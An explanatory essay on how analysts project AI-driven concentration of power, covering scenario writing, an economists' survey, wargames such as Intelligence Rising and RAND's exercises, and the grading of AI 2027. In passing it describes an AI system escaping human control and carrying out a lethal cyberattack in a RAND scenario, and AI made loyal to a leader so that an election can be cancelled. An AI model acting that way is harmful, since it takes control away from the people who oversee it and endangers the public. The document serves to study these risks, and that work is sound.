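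The claim that AI could let a few people take over a country is hard to criticise because it leaves out nearly everything that would have to happen. In the 80,000 Hours interview, interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi said the details of such stories could make them feel like science fiction, but she still asked Hadshar for several, which gave her something specific to question. In one, a head of state has AI systems in the government and army trained to be personally loyal, and later cancels an election. Qureshi asked why nobody would stop this. Hadshar answered that AI might have replaced many of the officials who would have objected, and that AI systems might have no good way to report wrongdoing.

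Hadshar's answer adds two conditions the original claim did not mention, and an analyst can now investigate both. For example, if the law still required human officials to carry out the cancellation, the story would need another explanation. Someone who had heard only the general claim might have given it a 10 percent probability without noticing that it required so many officials to be gone.

Detail can also justify a higher estimate. Suppose an analyst gives a company takeover a 2 percent chance, then writes a scenario in which the company wins by supplying the army with its software, and gives that scenario alone a 3 percent chance. The two estimates are inconsistent, and if the analyst still believes the 3 percent after checking it, the estimate for a takeover by any route has to rise to at least 3 percent. In that case, writing the scenario helped the analyst notice a possibility they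 had overlooked, as the mention of Poland may have done for some of the forecasters.

Detailed scenarios help identify the steps that lead to an outcome, but they are a poor guide to how likely it is. An analyst can write the story first, list its conditions, drop any that the outcome doesn't require, and estimate the probability of the rest one at a time. Writing an equally detailed story in which the takeover fails also helps, because it could fail in many dull ways that people would otherwise overlook. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios favour outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing.

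### Asking forecasters about a named level of progress

A survey can separate disagreement about how good AI will become from disagreement about what effects a given level of AI would have. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) did this for the American economy. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project with economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), it ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of exceptionally accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public.

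The respondents read about three levels of AI progress by 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people do. With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can shorten years of research to months or days. A level counted as reached only if AI could perform these tasks as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Karger and colleagues also reminded respondents that laws, customs and practical difficulties could delay the use of AI.

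Respondents gave each level a probability, then predicted economic growth, employment and the distribution of wealth at each level for 2030 and 2050. They also made an overall forecast. Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast* reports the economists' average probabilities for moderate and rapid progress, which leave 39 percent for slow progress, and InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives their median forecasts for the labour force participation rate, the percentage of adults who have a job or are looking for one:

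| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Labour force participation in 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |

In 2025, 62.6 percent of adults were in the labour force. The economists expected more than half to still be in it 20 years after AI had surpassed people at most tasks. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of all wealth by 2050 if progress was rapid. Karger and colleagues point out that these changes would be large but have parallels in American history, such as inequality before the Second World War.

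Growth forecasts were also moderate. The median respondent in every group expected about 2.5 percent a year overall, somewhat above the usual official forecasts. If progress was rapid, the median economist expected 3.3 percent in 2030 and 3.5 percent in 2050, while AI experts expected 3.7 and 5.3 percent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Over 20 years, an economy would double at 3.5 percent growth and become 2.8 times as large at 5.3 percent. Even 5.3 percent is slightly below the average for Sytsma's Agent World, and both are far below the growth that would let one country quickly outgrow the rest of the world.

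The economists disagreed widely around these medians. By InvestmentNews's figures, their forecasts for participation in 2050 under rapid progress ran from 45.5 percent at the 10th percentile to 61.0 percent at the 90th, which is barely below today's rate. That 15.5-point range is nearly four times the 4.2-point gap between the medians for slow and rapid progress. Karger and colleagues likewise found, in a formal analysis, that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they differed on what very capable AI would do to it, and much less because they differed on how fast AI would improve.

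Economists who came to expect superhuman AI might therefore still disagree about its consequences. For the same reason, changing the odds of rapid progress has little effect on the typical forecast. If we treat the medians in the table as averages, the economists' own probabilities imply a participation rate of about 57.6 percent in 2050. Raising the probability of rapid progress to 60 percent, with 30 percent for moderate and 10 percent for slow, lowers the rate only to 56.0 percent.

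The survey closed nine months before METR estimated that the time horizon of AI models was doubling every 3.6 months, so some respondents might now give rapid progress a probability above 14 percent. Because the survey asked for probabilities and conditional forecasts separately, readers can substitute their own probabilities and keep the conditional forecasts. This is a major advantage over asking for a single overall forecast.

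The conditional forecasts do not measure the effect of rapid AI progress. Labor force participation would probably fall anyway as the population ages, and a world with rapid progress by 2030 has probably also avoided a war over Taiwan's chip factories. Karger and colleagues addressed part of this problem by having experts estimate how much of the fall would be due to AI. Under rapid progress, the experts attributed roughly half of it to AI, or about 10 million jobs. Respondents also predicted the effects of intervening, by forecasting how six policies would change growth and participation.

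The three levels of progress describe what AI can do, but not who controls it. In a survey about power, forecasters could predict the outcome of the same level of progress twice, once with a company in control and once with a government. The questions would have to specify that change is equally fast in both cases. Otherwise, forecasters might reasonably treat company control as a sign of fast change, and their answers would contain the error in the worked example.

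Long-range forecasts by experts have a mixed record. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts*, Tetlock and his co-authors examined predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes in national borders. Accuracy fell faster over time on subjects where expertise gave no advantage. The nuclear result was somewhat fragile, since the specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had obtained a bomb before 2022 and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

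Predicting who will obtain AI is like predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, while predicting who will hold power afterwards may be more like predicting how borders will change. If so, experts deserve more trust on how quickly rivals will catch up than on whether a president or company will still be in charge in 25 years.

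## Testing the scenarios and using them to compare policies

A scenario can be wrong about how people would behave even if it is consistent and its probabilities were chosen carefully. Analysts look for such errors by having people act out a scenario, comparing old scenarios with later events, and challenging a policy's supporters to write a plausible story in which the policy works.

### Acting out a scenario

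Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed it to help decision-makers test their assumptions, according to the game's page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent.

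Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which it can describe in its own words, and decides which AI technologies to research. The teams commit at the same time and may keep some choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using each team's scores for military, cyber and diplomatic power and sometimes a dice roll. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it has to roll the dice to find out whether it is safe.

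*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In the games, companies usually developed AI faster than governments could respond. The Chinese government and its company often behaved like a single team, while American companies were more likely to act without their government's knowledge. The US government often formed partnerships with companies late in the game, but the companies tended to keep the final decision about deploying the most advanced AI.

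Leads were easy to lose. More than one team often reached the most advanced AI on the last turn, and a team could erase a rival's game-long advantage by stealing its research. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, but usually at least one team broke the agreement. No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, even though the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

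The rules partly explain some of these results. The designers let companies race ahead unless governments acted early, and they sped up technological progress to surprise the players. Nationalising a company was harder for a US team than for China, because the US team had to overcome opposition in Congress or the courts. The refusal to delay deployment is more informative, because the rules allowed a delay and many players already worried about AI safety, although wanting to win the game may have influenced their choice.

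The evidence also rests on the memories of three facilitators, who helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 games.

### RAND's exercises

RAND's Day After AGI exercises are shorter and focus on one government. Ten to 16 people typically play senior US national security officials for two hours. They discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, recommend a response to the president, and then learn that the situation has changed. By October 2025 RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, according to Girven, one of the researchers involved. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

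*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six sessions of the scenario most relevant to technological leads. The scenario begins with a report that China is spending $200 billion to build AGI within a year. An American company then announces it has reached AGI and asks the government for support. Participants who thought the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

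*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of another scenario, in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles and the government doesn't know who is responsible. Participants wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan, if China was responsible, but they wanted China's help with containment if an AI system had escaped human control. These responses were incompatible, so participants needed to know who controlled the technology before deciding what to do. In the second half, they learned that an AI system had acted on its own.

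RAND has used the same approach for other dangers and other governments. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants about a virus designed with AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers three exercises in which senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet ministers.

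### Why players are weak evidence about leaders

A player who starts a war in a game loses nothing if the war goes badly. A game also has a last turn, after which nobody can punish a broken promise, whereas real governments usually expect to deal with each other again. This may explain some of the broken agreements in Intelligence Rising.

Players may also know little about the people they represent. Most Intelligence Rising players came from Europe and North America, and none of the in-person games took place in China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. This is much stronger evidence of what these players believed about China than of what Chinese leaders would do. Even American players found it hard to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one.

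RAND asked its participants to represent the interests of an office without imitating anyone who had held it. In the robot exercise, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former US government officials and 33 were analysts. Such a discussion can show what a sensible official might want to know. It is unlikely to reproduce a decision like President Trump's in May 2026, when he called off a White House ceremony after a telephone call from a former adviser.

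More sessions would help only if the designers changed one thing at a time. To test whether it matters who controls the technology, they could run the same game with a company in the lead and then with a government in the lead. Suppose power became concentrated in six of ten games with a company ahead and three of ten with a government ahead. Even if the controller made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 37 percent of the time. The designers would need many more games, and the result would still describe how players behave rather than how real companies and governments would.

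Role-play is better at finding gaps in a projection. If a scenario assumes that a company will hand its model to the government, but several groups playing the company refuse, the analyst should explain why a real company would agree. Players can also suggest moves the analyst had not considered.

### Scoring AI 2027

Scoring compares a scenario's dated claims with what happened. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project graded their own scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on what they could measure was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and that most of the less measurable predictions were on schedule.

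| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| Best AI scores 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |
| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead among top American companies was 0 to 2 months |

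The 65 percent figure depends on how the graders combined the results. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged within each subject first. A plain average of all 15 would have been 75 percent. One of the scenario's original graphs contained an error. METR's time horizons were growing at 66 percent of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104 percent of the pace a corrected model implied.

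Some grades have changed since February. One of the graders later told the newsletter Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction and that company valuations were catching up. In another comment, the AI Futures Project said it may have been too harsh in grading how much AI was speeding up research, because it had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up's starting level.

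For a projection of power, the most important error is in the size of the lead. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, a lead of three to nine months gives a capability ratio of 1.8 to 5.7, while a lead of up to two months gives a ratio of at most 1.5. A reader of the grading also questioned whether any company was still ahead overall, since different companies led in different skills. If none was, the scenario was wrong to assume one clear leader.

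The grading provides almost no evidence about whether *AI 2027* is right about who ends up with power, because the struggle for control comes later in the story, after AI has automated most AI research. Being roughly right about software and revenue in 2025 is some evidence that its authors understand the technology, but it does not test their claims about presidents, companies and armies.

### Scoring the 2021 scenario

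Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, has a longer record because he published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scored 35 of the scenario's predictions for 2022 to 2024. Nineteen were right, nine were partly right or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. The share that was fully right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. The evaluator had the impression that the technical predictions had done better than the social ones, but spent only about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition.

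Kokotajlo gives a similar assessment of his own predictions in an interview by Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had correctly expected chatbots to lead to models that write out their reasoning, and then to agents that can use a computer. He made these predictions by asking at each stage what the obvious next step would be, though he thinks he was lucky to get the years right. He was too optimistic about how quickly companies could build chip factories.

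Kokotajlo's largest political error was to expect that AI would make persuasion and censorship so effective that by 2026 American liberals and conservatives would use largely separate versions of the internet. He told Collier that he had extended a trend from 2021, when many technology companies seemed to favour the left. Then Elon Musk bought Twitter, some companies moved towards Donald Trump, and others tried to look neutral. Kokotajlo is still unsure how much AI propaganda exists, because the people who run it do not publish their results.

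He did foresee the conflict between the United States and China over chips, although he put it in 2024 and it began in 2022, so the record doesn't show that political forecasting is hopeless. But researchers in many companies were likely to find the next technical step sooner or later, whereas the politics of the internet changed partly because one man bought a company. Projections of power often depend on individual decisions like that.

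The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027 and a contest between the United States and China, made a mistake similar to the one about leads in *AI 2027*. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of the essay's eight major predictions to be on track and one, that open models would fade, to be clearly wrong, with the rest undecided. Both forecasts put leading companies further ahead of everyone else than they turned out to be, which made concentrated power look more likely. Two cases are too few to establish a general bias, but they are a reason to test any projection with a shorter lead.

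*What 2026 Looks Like* became famous partly because its predictions did well. Many other people have written scenarios that nobody has scored.

A conditional projection is harder to score than a forecast. If an analyst writes that nationalising AI companies would lead to a dictatorship, and no government nationalises them, nobody can tell from events whether the analyst was right. Analysts can help by including smaller claims that others can check in the meantime, such as how quickly a government can obtain a company's model, how long rivals take to copy it, and whether officials obey a disputed order. Scoring claims about technology, companies' leads over rivals, and politics separately would keep accurate claims in one area from hiding errors in another.

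### Writing a story in which the policy works

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project proposes that people who recommend a policy should test it by writing a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. At each stage, the writer should ask what happens next and whether everyone in the scenario is doing what best serves their interests. For example, if a government could gain by breaking a treaty, the writer has to explain why it doesn't.

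Working through a policy in a scenario exposes problems that are easy to miss in a short argument. Someone who wants the United States to beat China to AGI has to say what it would do with a one-year lead. It might sabotage Chinese laboratories, sell its AI to China, or enjoy faster economic growth until China caught up, and these choices lead to very different distributions of power. Someone who wants to make AI companies legally liable for harm has to explain how liability would help if a company were about to lose control of its AI while a Chinese rival was two months behind.

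The AI Futures Project found such a problem in its own plan. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers. While writing the scenario, the team realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. The team added an urgent programme to develop it, which also changed what it recommended governments do now.

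The same test is useful for proposals about who should control AGI. Suppose an advocate of a national project says that Congress will supervise it. In the story, the president orders the project's AI to spy on political opponents and tells the project's staff to keep this secret. The advocate has to explain how Congress would find out and who could stop the AI. If only the president's appointees could stop it, the plan needs another safeguard.

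A policy can pass the test by working in one plausible story and still fail in many others. The AI Futures Project warns that writers can become too attached to their story or mistake its detail for understanding. A reader objected that leaders such as Trump often act on impulse, so a story in which everyone follows their interests may be unrealistic. An analyst can partly address this objection by rewriting the story with a leader who makes a serious mistake.

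### AI 2040 and its critics

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* applies the test to a complete plan. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, shortly before AI companies would have automated their research. Governments delay superintelligence until 2040. They require companies to publish all their AI research, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The two countries also accept that each could destroy the other's AI computing power. *AI 2040* recommends adopting the plan, but presents what follows adoption as a prediction.

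The plan tries to prevent concentrated power mainly by eliminating large leads and secret projects. Critics responding to the AI Futures Project's announcement questioned whether that would be safe. One argued that if researchers could publish freely, somebody would probably discover how to build superintelligence with modest computing power, which would make limits on large data centres useless. This critic wanted governments to stop researchers from sharing important discoveries.

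Kokotajlo answered that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but he was open to them if they had political support and their drawbacks could be reduced. The plan also includes measures to slow improvements in algorithms. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials jointly supervised secret research, both governments would learn of any breakthrough, and either could use it without telling the other. Publishing the research, however, could give too many people dangerous knowledge.

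Other critics preferred to restrict the supply of computing power and let algorithms improve, or to delay superintelligence by more than 25 years, which *AI 2040* includes as Plan S. Kokotajlo agreed that Plan S was a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A. The scenario gives the alternatives much less space than Plan A, so readers cannot compare them fairly. A better test would give each plan an equally detailed story, ideally written by someone who supports it, and then let the plan's opponents rewrite the ending.

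### Choosing a policy when the scenario is unknown

A government may have to choose a policy before it knows which scenario it is in. Suppose it can create a single national AGI project or leave development to several companies. The analyst considers three cases: the government stays accountable, a leader uses the government to seize power, or a foreign rival is close behind. The scores below are invented, and higher is better:

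| | Accountable government | Leader seizes power | Rival close behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single national project | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Several companies | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The project does better if the government stays accountable or a rival is close, perhaps because the project can coordinate research and security. It does much worse if a leader seizes power, because that leader gets all the best AI at once.

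Expected value is the average score, weighted by how likely each case is. Let p be the probability that a leader seizes power, and suppose the other two cases are equally likely. Then:

expected value of the project = 8 × (1 − p)/2 + 0 × p + 6 × (1 − p)/2 = 7 − 7p

expected value of the companies = 6 × (1 − p)/2 + 5p + 3 × (1 − p)/2 = 4.5 + 0.5p

The project has the higher expected value only if p is below one third. If p is 10 percent, the project's expected value is 6.3 and the companies' is 4.55. If p is 50 percent, the values are 3.5 and 4.75.

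An analyst who has no confidence in any value of p can compare regrets instead. The regret of a policy in a given case is the difference between its score and the best score available in that case:

| | Accountable government | Leader seizes power | Rival close behind | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single national project | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Several companies | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A government that wants to keep its greatest regret as small as possible would choose the companies. The main weakness of this rule is that the government would make the same choice even if a seizure of power had only a one percent chance. If the government has good evidence that a seizure is very unlikely, it should use that evidence.

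The rule can also give odd results when someone adds an option. Suppose a third policy, an immediate treaty with the rival, scores 2, 1 and 9. The best score with a rival close behind is now 9, so the greatest regret rises to 6 for the companies but stays at 5 for the project. The treaty's greatest regret is also 6. The government would switch from the companies to the project, even though it rejected the treaty and the scores of the other two policies had not changed.

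Regret is often more useful for improving a policy than for choosing one. All of the project's regret comes from the case where a leader seizes power. If Congress had its own copy of the AI and the project's systems refused illegal orders, the project might score 3 in that case instead of 0. Its greatest regret would then fall to 2, which is lower than the companies' greatest regret.

The policy may also affect the probabilities. Suppose that a leader would seize power in 40 percent of futures with a national project, but only 10 percent of those with several companies. The project is then worth 4.2 and the companies 4.55. An analyst who used the average of 25 percent for both would get 5.25 for the project and about 4.6 for the companies, and would wrongly choose the project.

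Some measures are worth taking in almost any scenario. Participants in RAND's robot exercise looked for "no-regret" responses that made sense whoever was behind the attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. These still cost money, so there would be some regret if no attack came. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a larger policy of this kind, in which the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win a race or slow AI down.

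### What the scores assume

More evidence cannot settle the value judgements in the scores. Giving a national project a score of 0 if its leader seizes power makes the loss of democracy only eight points worse than the best outcome. Someone who thinks such a government could last for centuries might score it −20. The project would then have the higher expected value only if the chance of a seizure were below about 9 percent.

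The scores also depend on whose interests count. An American official might give an 8 to the scenario in which an accountable American government has a national project, while someone in Brazil, who could not vote for that government, might give it a 3. A Chinese official might prefer the scenario with a close rival, since the rival could be China. Analysts should therefore publish separate scores for wealth, political freedom, safety and the interests of other countries before combining them. Readers who disagree with the weights can then change them without repeating the projection.

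### How scenarios affect their readers

People who read or act out a scenario may behave differently afterwards. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw large changes in some players' beliefs, including greater acceptance that AI could transform society. After years of watching simulated races end badly, the facilitators also became more worried about war and more willing to accept China reaching the most advanced AI first, provided that an agreement protected Western countries' independence. These lessons came partly from rules the facilitators had written themselves. Astral Codex Ten recounts that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, so his scenario about AI companies helped him get a job at one.

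A projection can help bring about what it describes. If officials read that the first country with AGI will dominate the world, they may start a race they would otherwise have avoided. Frelinger and Mueller consider this expectation a danger in its own right, and the participants in RAND's exercise who had this expectation recommended more aggressive action. Officials in rival countries might read the same scenario and conclude that they have to attack before it is too late.

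A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. If a scenario about a president using AI to cancel an election persuades Congress to require that military AI obey the law, the election may go ahead. Someone scoring the scenario later would record a failed prediction, even though the scenario had done what its author wanted. Authors can make such cases easier to judge by stating in advance which actions would make their prediction fail and how likely they think readers are to take them.

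Before publishing, an author can ask what each group in the scenario would do after reading it. A scenario in which the leading country wins by striking first could frighten the country that loses. Publishing it beside an equally detailed scenario in which a first strike fails, or the two countries reach an agreement, would give officials on both sides another outcome to plan for.
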